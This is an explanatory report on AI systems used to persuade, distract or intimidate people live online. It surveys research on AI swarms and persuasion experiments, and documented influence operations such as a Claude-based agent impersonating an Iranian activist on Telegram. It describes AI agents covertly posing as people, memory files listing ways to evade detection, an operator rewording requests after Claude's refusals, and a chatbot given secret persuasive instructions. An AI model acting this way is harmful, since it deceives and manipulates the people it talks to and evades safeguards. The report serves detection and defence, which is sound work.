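# Detecting and countering live AI-generated persuasion, distraction and intimidation on online platforms

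## What is live AI-generated persuasion, distraction and intimidation?

Live AI-generated persuasion, distraction and intimidation is the use of AI systems to reply to people while they post or talk online, in order to change their minds, divert their discussion or make them stop speaking. It can happen in comment threads, private messages, livestream chats or calls. The systems use language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next and can hold a conversation. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks, such as reading a thread and posting a reply, with little human direction. An AI-run account is a social media account for which an AI system writes and sends posts or replies, with or without human supervision. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and directs such accounts, and the target is the person or group the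 operator wants to affect.

Live AI-generated persuasion, distraction and intimidation belong to the wider field of influence operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the maker of the Claude models, defines these operations as efforts to manipulate political, civic or public discourse in order to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, typically while hiding who is responsible. Much of this work still consists of articles and posts that operators prepare in advance.

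### What "live" means

A system counts as live when it responds within seconds or minutes to what people have just said. A simple test is whether the message would have been different if the other person had written something else. Even a precisely targeted advertisement fails this test. So do the batches of fifty tweets that, according to Anthropic, one Kenyan operator requested from Claude, because readers' replies could not change the later tweets in a batch. A scripted bot that posts the same slogan whenever a keyword appears also fails, even though it responds quickly. Someone who pastes a neighbour's comment into a chatbot and posts its answer three minutes later passes, even though a person did the posting.

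The writer of an article has to guess at readers' doubts, but a live system can ask a reader about their doubts and address them.

### Three aims

An operator uses persuasion to change a belief, distraction to change the subject under discussion, and intimidation to make someone less willing to speak. An invented example illustrates all three. A town council will vote on Thursday on whether to turn a row of parking spaces into a bus lane, and an operator wants the lane approved. Ruth, who owns a flower shop on the street, writes in the town's online group that the council counted traffic in August, when the schools were shut, and that she will ask about it at the meeting.

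If the operator chooses persuasion, an account called Tom, presented as a father of two, replies to Ruth within two minutes. He writes that the August count bothered him too until he saw the October one, and asks what worries her most. Ruth mentions deliveries, and Tom's next comment is about loading bays. Three more accounts agree with him, and Ruth begins to suspect she is the only doubter on the street. All four accounts belong to the operator. This false impression that many independent people agree is called synthetic consensus.

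An operator can distract people from Ruth's question without changing her opinion. One of the operator's accounts asks why anyone trusts a council that spent so much on the Christmas lights, a subject on which her real neighbours have strong views. Whenever somebody returns to the traffic count, another account posts a new remark about the lights, tailored to whoever commented last. By evening, Ruth's question is ninety comments up the page. A cruder method is flooding, which means posting so much material that the original discussion becomes hard to find or follow.

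Intimidation might come as a private message. A stranger asks Ruth whether hers is the shop by the bridge, and adds that people remember who spoiled things for the town. When she asks who is writing, the stranger gives no name but mentions what time she locks up. Ruth stays at home on Thursday, though her opinion of the August count has not changed.

These aims call for different defences. A fact-check of Tom's October figures would weaken the persuasion, but it wouldn't address the remarks about Christmas lights, which may all be true, or the private message. Rebutting a distraction even helps it, since an angry reply keeps the wrong subject going as well as a friendly one does. The aims also overlap. Four agreeing accounts may convince one reader and make another feel too outnumbered to speak. A single comment is rarely enough to prove the aim behind it, because real neighbours complain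 about Christmas lights too.

### The operating cycle

A live system repeats the same cycle whether it aims to persuade, distract or intimidate. Software collects the new posts in a thread, or transcribes a caller's speech, and passes the text to the language model along with any notes on earlier conversations. The system or its operator then chooses whom to answer, since most participants are of no use to the operator. The target might be a wavering voter if the aim is persuasion, a commenter who never lets a quarrel drop if it is distraction, or the one resident who has promised to speak if it is intimidation. The model writes a reply in a persona, an invented or stolen identity with a name, a history and a manner of writing. The account posts the reply, either automatically or after a person approves it. The software then records the response, which may be an answer, a like, a deleted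 comment or silence, and the next round starts from that record. The system also keeps track of what the persona has said about itself, so that details such as the number of children it claims to have stay the same from week to week.

The same cycle has honest uses. In July 2024 Meta launched AI Studio, which lets influencers build a bot that answers followers in their own tone, with the replies labelled as AI. *The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025) discusses that tool and sorts AI personas by how far a human controls them and how openly they show who or what is operating them. These can vary separately, since a fully automatic account may disclose that it is automated and a covert account may have a person approving every word. Disclosure would stop Tom from passing as a fellow parent. It would help Ruth less with the private message, because a threat from a labelled bot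 still shows that somebody knows when she locks up.

### From scripted bots to agents

Early bots followed scripts. They repeated slogans, inflated the counts of likes and shares, and posted on schedules set by hand. Operators who wanted real argument had to hire people, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did for its 2016 campaign on Twitter. Staff can answer objections, but each answer takes working time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, uses that campaign to illustrate the limits of human-run operations in cost, pace and the number of approaches staff can try.

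The idea of automating the argument itself predates the technology that made it practical. Matt Chessen's *The MADCOM Future* (Atlantic Council, 2017) describes a hypothetical system that infers a person's personality and politics from online data, controls several accounts on the platforms that person uses, and produces tailored content, from comments to full articles. Chessen uses "MADCOM" to mean AI built into machine-driven communication tools.

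IBM had by then spent five years on a machine that could argue with a person in real time. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, Project Debater. In its debates, each side had 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion. The sides then took turns speaking, and each gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two minutes. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

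Most of the machine's material came from argument mining. Before any debate, software split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them. Once it received the motion, the system retrieved sentences likely to contain a claim or evidence, ranked them with neural networks and classified each as for or against. It gathered the other side's likely arguments in the same way. The system also had a collection of passages that people had written or edited to fit many debates of the same type. For example, the argument that a ban will create a black market can be made against almost any proposed ban.

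The live part of the system was its rebuttal. Before the opponent spoke, the system listed claims the opponent might make. IBM's speech recognition then transcribed the speech, other components checked which listed claims had come up, and the system answered those with the counter-arguments or opposing evidence it had matched to them. If the opponent made a claim that wasn't on the list, the system could at best give a stock response to a loaded word such as "harmful". To organize its speeches, the system removed repeated arguments, grouped the rest by meaning, found a theme for each group (such as poverty), and fitted the strongest groups and arguments into a template.

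Project Debater made its public debut on 11 February 2019 against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championship, on whether to subsidise preschool. Slonim and colleagues also tested it on 78 motions. Reviewers who did not know where the speeches came from rated its openings above those of every other automatic system, including one built on the early language model GPT-2, but below those of expert debaters. On 50 of the motions, they gave it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for a "decent performance". The reviewers read transcripts instead of hearing the speeches live. Rebuttal, including the restatement of the opponent's claims, made up only about 14 per cent of the output. The system also made odd mistakes, such as using arguments about livestock on a motion about increasing artificial insemination.

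Slonim and colleagues concluded that humans were still better at debate, and presumed that no single end-to-end model could readily do the whole job. Language models proved that presumption wrong within a few years. One model can now read an objection and write an answer, even on a topic nobody has built an index for. Agents then made it possible for AI to find the conversation and post the answer as well.

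### AI swarms

Project Debater appeared on a stage under its own name. The current worry is about many AI-run accounts working together under false names. Meta's term for the older form of this is coordinated inauthentic behaviour: accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people about who is speaking. Meta judges it by conduct and not by content. Schroeder and colleagues argue that language models make a different kind of operation possible, and define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

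1. maintains persistent identities and memory;
2. coordinates toward shared objectives while varying tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to human responses;
4. operates with minimal human oversight; and
5. can deploy across platforms.

Tom and his three friends would qualify if they remembered Ruth from last month's argument about the library, supported one another in different words, changed their approach when she mentioned deliveries, acted without human direction, and could continue in the town's Telegram channel. Conventional networks of fake accounts rely on repetition and rigid schedules, which tend to expose them.

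Schroeder and colleagues try to separate documented trends from projections, though some of their sentences about swarms are in the present tense and easy to misread as reports. They count as documented the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign, deepfakes in the 2024 elections of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory conversations in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. They also include the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of domains, apparently to get the text into the training data of language models. None of these is a swarm. People ran the 2016 campaign, a deepfake is a finished recording, and the Pravda sites have few human visitors to converse with.

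The projections are much larger. One adversary could run thousands of personas, which could harass a journalist or dissident while adjusting to each response. A swarm might also conduct millions of small trials, comparing versions of a message and spreading whichever did better. Cheap AI text could make human conversation hard to find. Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank posts and earn money. Jonas Kunst, the article's last author, said in UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), "We're not predicting outcomes, but the capability curve is clear." This fits the evidence, since the components exist separately but their combination at scale is still a forecast.

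Nine months later the forecast was still a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. Their follow-up also loosens the definition. It asks for "some degree of operational autonomy" in place of minimal oversight, leaves presence on several platforms out of the defining properties, and treats those properties as matters of degree. A large volume of AI-generated political text does not make a swarm on this account, and neither does a set of fake accounts reposting central messages on a timetable. The follow-up sets out four levels:

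1. AI-assisted content production, where people use models to write, translate or vary messages.
2. Coordinated synthetic personas, where many accounts have distinct identities but people still largely direct them.
3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning, where agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Goal-revising swarms, where agents also change the campaign's intermediate objectives. This level is speculative.

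Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come before autonomous ones, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and trusted accounts while models supply volume and variation. Live manipulation is also possible below the upper levels. One person with one chatbot and one false profile could have written to Ruth about her closing time, so the absence of proven swarms is weak evidence about how often live manipulation happens.

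### Who can see what

The developer (the company that makes the language model) sees prompts, which are the instructions and material that an operator feeds into the model. A social media site usually sees an operation once its content is circulating, as Anthropic points out, whereas prompts may reveal it to the developer earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and drafting material. Anthropic adds that it can no longer see an operation once it is live. That limit is probably less sharp for conversations than for articles, because the target's answers have to go back into the model before it can respond to them.

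Even then the developer cannot tell from the prompts alone whether anybody posted the reply or who read it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes, for example, romance scammers whose inputs suggested hundreds of simultaneous targets, a figure the company could not verify. Operators also divide their work among several models. Some run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do.

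The platform can see when each account opened, where it logs in from, what it posts and when, and how many people viewed its posts, but it can't see any prompt used to write them. Tom's remark about loading bays looks ordinary on its own, and only his connection with the other three accounts gives the platform a reason to examine it more closely. The platform also has the best record of how many people a post reached, which is hard to predict from the text. OpenAI found that some posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and judged that the popularity of the posting accounts was a more likely cause than the use of AI.

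The target sees only text, a name and a picture. When operators used Claude to pose as a real Iranian activist and talk politics with his contacts, the contacts did not realise, as far as Anthropic knows, that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Ruth is in the same position with Tom, who might be a neighbour, a paid commenter or a program. His comments could be the same in all three cases.

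## Who has used AI to comment and converse live?

Influence operators use AI widely, but few of the operations that companies and governments have exposed involved a model replying to real people live. In the clearest case, operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used Claude to write to an activist's contacts on Telegram in his name. More often, operators used models to write posts in batches, invent profiles, or comment on what their own accounts had posted.

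### Two early botnets

Fake accounts on Twitter were already using ChatGPT to reply to one another in 2023. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, summarises a study by Yang and Menczer of fox8, a network of more than a thousand accounts. They posted machine-written text and stolen images, promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites, and spread harmful comments. The Observatory names no operator, though the choice of sites suggests a financial motive. Because the accounts were replying to one another, their threads looked busy to other users, but ChatGPT did not have to answer a stranger's objections. The accounts' coordination revealed that they were fake, while software that classified their text could not distinguish them from people.

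A Russian operation exposed a year later used AI to help create fictitious profiles, a narrower use than holding conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) and the seizure of two domain names. RT, the Russian state news network, had developed the bot farm, and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used the profiles, many of them supposedly of Americans, to promote messages supporting Russian government aims. The attribution rests on investigators' affidavits, a firmer basis than most company reports offer. X suspended the remaining accounts.

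### Prepared material in live settings

A livestream can consist entirely of material prepared weeks before. Anthropic describes one person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, who used Claude to write false news in Bengali for streams on Facebook Live, YouTube and TikTok. The person's program, "fake_news_3.py", requested batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Further steps turned the text into audio and video, and a second script scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. Viewers can usually comment on a stream, but their comments could not change text that was already written.

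The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories favouring the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The operator wanted them to be simple enough for rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work. It saw videos matching the output on several channels, but could not identify all of those that carried it.

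Anthropic traced an election platform in Malaysia to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The claim that the platform worked live came from the company's own documents, which advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The company used Claude's programming tool to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts on X. The software made each account look like an ordinary user's for a while before putting it to work, and regularly changed the account's cookies and internet address. A customer could set how many artificial views each politician should receive, and Anthropic saw one request for a million views on the prime minister's account.

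Anthropic describes the platform's accounts inflating numbers and spreading rewritten news, but gives no example of one answering a voter. The platform's targeting was more elaborate, combining census data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform also ran a fake news site and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. When Claude declined some of this work, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. The operator's own dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not check those figures.

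Comments are harder to classify than videos because a comment written in advance can look like a reply when it appears under a post. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iranian operation that prompted ChatGPT in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as local residents then posted them on X. Such a comment may suit the thread it appears in, but the model did not write it for anyone there.

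Several of OpenAI's cases from 2026 do not establish whether the operators used AI to comment and converse live. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign, probably from China, against building data centres in the United States. Its operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and posted the results on several platforms, posing as Americans from various backgrounds. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026), the campaign achieved "basically nothing".

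In October OpenAI banned accounts behind seven fake journalists run from Iran. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that the seven bylines appeared on almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The operation also generated social media comments about the US-Iran war. But it mainly planted long articles under false names, and its comments may or may not have responded to other people's views.

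### Comments that fit the post

By mid-2026, networks of coordinated inauthentic behaviour routinely used some AI. Meta identified generative AI in every network covered by its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which the company had removed mainly in the first half of the year. The networks often used AI for profile photographs or graphics, but one run from Israel used it to automate comments.

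Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to this network. The operators called their method "Mother-Child". The mothers were Pages and Instagram accounts posing as local news sources, religious organisations, activists and civic groups. Clusters of cruder, automated accounts, the children, mass-produced comments relevant to whatever a mother had posted, to boost engagement so that more people would see the post. They did this through one AI company's programming interface, which lets software send text to a model and receive an answer. Meta does not name the company.

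These comments partly meet the test for live use, since a different post would have drawn a different comment. But the post usually came from the same operator, so the system was mostly replying to its own posts in public, as fox8 had. The comments were probably more useful to the operator for faking consensus than for arguing. A reader who came across a post from an unfamiliar activist would have found several commenters who seemed to have read it and had something to add.

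A small cluster of the bots did go beyond the network's own posts, posting and commenting about the New York City mayoral campaign in local Facebook Groups. Meta does not report that these bots continued a conversation with anyone who replied to them.

Meta links the network to individuals in Israel and assesses that it was a business, probably working for several clients. Its messages had little in common, which fits that assessment. The network criticised candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections and ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. It also spread party propaganda in Togo and Gabon, and attacked the governments of Iran and Angola.

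Anthropic found a similar business in France, where an advertising agency called LKM Company ran about 70 invented news sites. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on and spread the material. Claude is known to have written and rewritten the articles, at least 8,913 of them in about 20 languages. The commenting accounts were fake, but Anthropic does not say that a model wrote their comments.

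Meta removed an Iranian network whose members posed as American students, activists and graphic designers. They tagged real journalists and politicians and proposed working together on content. AI made some of the network's content, but Meta does not report that AI wrote these approaches.

### Agents on open-weight models

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had handed much larger parts of their influence campaigns to AI agents. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) relays the main findings. The operators modified open-weight models from China to get around safeguards, then used them to build agents that could operate software without constant prompting. Hundreds of these agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, and filled them with false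 material about politics and current events. US officials told the Times that this was one of the first cases in which agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign.

Adelson (2026), in *Especially Disturbing and Dangerous*, a Hebrew report on the investigation for the Israeli site ynet, writes that the agents also responded to other users and inflamed public discussion, almost without human involvement. These responses make the systems live, which posting alone would not. US intelligence agencies and outside security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. The Iranian accounts posed as American citizens, according to Walla's *The New Bot Army* (2026), another Israeli report on the findings.

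The case with the most public detail is IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. The Times reported that IntelEye used about 1,000 AI-run accounts to manipulate political discussion ahead of Israel's elections. The accounts used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

IntelEye's co-founder Maor Sellek rejected that description of the company's purpose, telling the Times that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns." Sellek said the work with DeepSeek was defensive research, meant to show how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection of such misuse. He said the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, without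 much success.

The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about why. Posting on both sides of the Netanyahu question is consistent with a test, since a tester may not care which side a bot takes, but also with an attempt to inflame an argument or a demonstration for future clients. The purpose matters a lot for judging IntelEye, but even a defensive operation would have misled any Israeli voter who took one of the comments for a neighbour's opinion.

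Sellek's figures also indicate that agents did not do everything. IntelEye bought ready-made accounts, whereas the networks in the Times's general description opened their own. Nine out of ten of the purchased accounts were not operational, which suggests that getting and keeping accounts was harder than producing comments.

Other evidence from 2026 makes wide adoption look doubtful. Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* found that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts halved their volume of posts between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts on X fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country over those years, with no major increase. The firm concluded that the accounts' operators were probably using AI to improve their content, and were not widely using agents to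 create accounts.

Both findings can be right. A few groups may run thousands of accounts through AI agents while most operators work as they did before, and Two Six Technologies could count only the accounts it recognised. Some operations also still use large staffs. CyberScoop, citing evidence from OpenAI, describes Chinese operations to silence critics that involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models.

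The Times investigation describes the closest thing so far to the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues forecast. But automatic sign-ups, posts and replies would not be enough to make such a swarm without lasting memory and adaptation.

### Conversations with real people

The strongest evidence of AI conversing with targets comes from a campaign that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group in exile. The operators cloned a real activist's personal Telegram account. They told a Claude-based agent, in Persian, that it was now the activist, and had it read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran.

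The contacts already knew the activist, so they had less reason to wonder who was writing than if the operators had used an invented persona like Tom. The operators analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages from the conversations and built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also collected details of individuals from more than 500 social media channels and grouped these people by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, to help tailor later messages to their readers.

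As well as holding conversations, the cloned accounts in one instance sent a fabricated breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. The campaign also ran Instagram accounts on coordinated schedules, and made talking avatars that looked like ordinary Iranians to promote the programme of Maryam Rajavi, a leader of the movement.

The agent, which the operators called Viktor, kept long-term memory files listing words to avoid, sources to use and ways to escape detection. These files let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. In the wider campaign, however, a committee approved work and correctors passed it to managers for review. It is unclear whether anyone approved the individual Telegram replies.

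Anthropic could see the prompts, so it has good evidence that the conversations took place. Its evidence about the organisation behind them is mixed. At least four of the people involved worked for official media of the MEK's political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, but they shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic thinks central direction is likely but says it cannot verify how much there was. It does not report whether any of the activist's contacts changed their minds.

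An operator whom Anthropic describes as aligned with the Chinese government also used Claude to talk to possible informants in Syria. The operator wanted information on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. (Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from western China.) Anthropic classifies the case as surveillance, but the operator used private messages to try to persuade people live. The operator wrote in Chinese and did not know Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the answers in real time. It also acted as an Arabic-speaking consultant who checked the drafts for dialect, military terms and likely effect on the reader.

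In the Syrian operation, the operator used Claude to turn bulk messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into structured records. These included profiles of people who might be easier to recruit because of money troubles, separation from family or disillusionment. The operator then offered some people payment for reports on the units. Anthropic suspects that the results were for a case officer, but has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

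In both cases the operators put a lot of effort into each person they approached. Days of preparation may be worthwhile for an activist's trusted contact or a potential informant, but rarely for a stranger under a Facebook post. This may be why the conversations were found in private messages, while public threads got low-effort comments. Alternatively, live conversation in public threads may be harder to prove, because the evidence is split between the AI developer and the platform.

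### How many people they reached

Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution. Category One means material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread and more public exposure. Meta publishes follower counts instead, so its figures are not directly comparable.

| Operation | Model | Did AI answer real people live? | Reported reach |
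|---|---|---|---|
| MEK-linked campaign | Claude | Yes, on Telegram | Category Two |
| Israeli for-hire network | Not named | Rarely, as most comments were on its own posts | About 248,000 Instagram followers and 32,500 Page followers |
| IntelEye | DeepSeek | It commented on posts, but no lasting exchanges are known | Little success, by its co-founder's account |
| Malaysian platform | Claude | No known replies | Category Two |
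| LKM Company | Claude | No known replies | Category Two |
| Bangladeshi livestreams | Claude | No | Category Three |
| Kenyan tweet batches | Claude | No | Category One |

Most of the content that Anthropic found in its nine influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The material that reached the most real people went out through Russian state media, including radio and television, which already had audiences before Claude wrote for them. A Russian operation promoting a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, according to Meta, but had only about 200 followers on each service when Meta removed it. OpenAI found that 34 of 36 articles it sampled from the institute's website were copied from elsewhere on the internet.

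The Israeli for-hire network had a quarter of a million Instagram followers, which makes it look like an exception. But Meta does not say how many of them were real people, and a network whose business was inflating engagement might well have inflated its own follower count. Even the real followers may not have read the automated comments.

The low figures do not necessarily mean that the method fails. Anthropic stopped several of these campaigns before they could find an audience, and the Breakout Scale measures how far material spreads, which suits articles and videos better than private conversation. The Bangladeshi videos received a higher category than the MEK-linked campaign because they appeared on channels across several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience beyond those accounts. A conversation on Telegram would stay in a low category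 even if it persuaded everyone who took part. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear whether such campaigns influence public opinion at all.

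## Can live AI conversation or an artificial crowd change minds?

Talking with a language model can change people's political opinions, and it changes them more than reading a message from the same model does. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that paid people to talk with the model. When researchers hid the persuasion inside everyday use of a chatbot, the effect was about a tenth as large. There is less evidence on artificial crowds. Agreement among AI speakers can sway people, but researchers have mostly shown this in small chat experiments and games.

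### Paid conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments covering 707 political issues with about 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to take. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The researchers measured a conversation's effect as the difference between participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

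Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41 per cent) further than its message did, and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52 per cent) further. The manuscript that *Science* accepted has the same figures and also gives the effects of the messages alone, 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. The 6.1 is probably a misprint, since 2.94 is 41 per cent of about 7.2.

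A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, which is three or four points on the scale. These points don't convert directly into votes, because someone can move from 30 to 40 and still disagree with the statement, or move only from 48 to 52 and change sides.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments around real elections, including the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian election. The chatbots measurably swayed voters' choices, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Elections are a harder test than an obscure policy question because most voters already have a view of the candidates. But the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot for a survey may be more open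 to its arguments than a distracted voter.

### Facts, training and personal details

The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the models simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points on average, while telling them to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.60 points. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. An expert writing for Science Media Centre Spain concluded from this work and Lin's that dense information mattered more than emotional manipulation or personal targeting.

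Across all the conversations, 81 per cent of the claims counted as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use facts. A model that makes 25 claims in one short conversation may run out of true ones. The false claims do not seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

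Personal details about participants made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models a participant's opening view and the reasons for it. They also trained models on conversations paired with each person's age, gender, party and ideology. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. That is surprisingly little, given how much effort real operators put into profiling their targets. The psychological profiles in the MEK-linked campaign may have been more useful for deciding whom to approach than for improving the arguments.

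Further training made a bigger difference. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for open-weight models. It raised one small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could copy the method without any developer noticing, but would need thousands of recorded conversations with people who rated their opinions before and after, and a comment thread supplies only likes and replies.

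Developers can also make a model more persuasive without making it larger. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.50 points, although the two were probably the same size. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues predicted a gain of only 1.59 points from using ten times as much computing power in training. The newer version's claims were also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

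Facts seem to matter less for getting people to act than for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Telling models to argue from facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An operator who wants the bus lane might therefore do better to get its existing supporters to Thursday's meeting than to spend the evening trying to persuade Ruth.

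### AI at human speed

Project Debater's speeches fell short of expert debaters' speeches, but current models beat such debaters in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and ordinary survey workers by 8.2. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real money for Save the Children.

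The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Coaching the debaters against the AI for eight hours narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. When the AI also had to write about 51 words at a time and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A chatbot that admits to being one can answer Ruth instantly with 300 words, but she would soon become suspicious if Tom, posing as a father of two, did the same. To pass as a neighbour, he has to give up the speed and length that put AI ahead of the champions. He would still be a strong opponent, because the slowed-down AI matched the coached debaters, who moved people 9.7 points, and an operator can run many copies of it at once.

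### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month, once people were used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary version for eight weeks, after which each person in one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

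The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question, on paying everyone $1,500 a month, as a vote. The covert arguments shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

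One reason is that the arguments seldom reached anyone. The researchers paid people to hold ten conversations a week and chose basic income, a subject that connects easily with jobs and money, but the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the home page, but 40 per cent still reached the end without seeing any mention of basic income.

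The rarity of covert arguments does not fully explain their weak effect. For people who received at least one because of the instructions, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. They also ranked people by how many openings their earlier conversations would have given the chatbot. The top third received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income against 212 in the open conversation, so they had little room for the dense information that works in paid experiments. The models were capable of persuading people, as they moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a separate paid experiment on the same subject.

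Users of the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue more forcefully would risk losing more users.

### The exposure problem

To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion ensure that participants receive the message by paying them, so they measure only acceptance. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both steps when they compared the cost of persuading voters through chatbots with the cost of ordinary campaigning.

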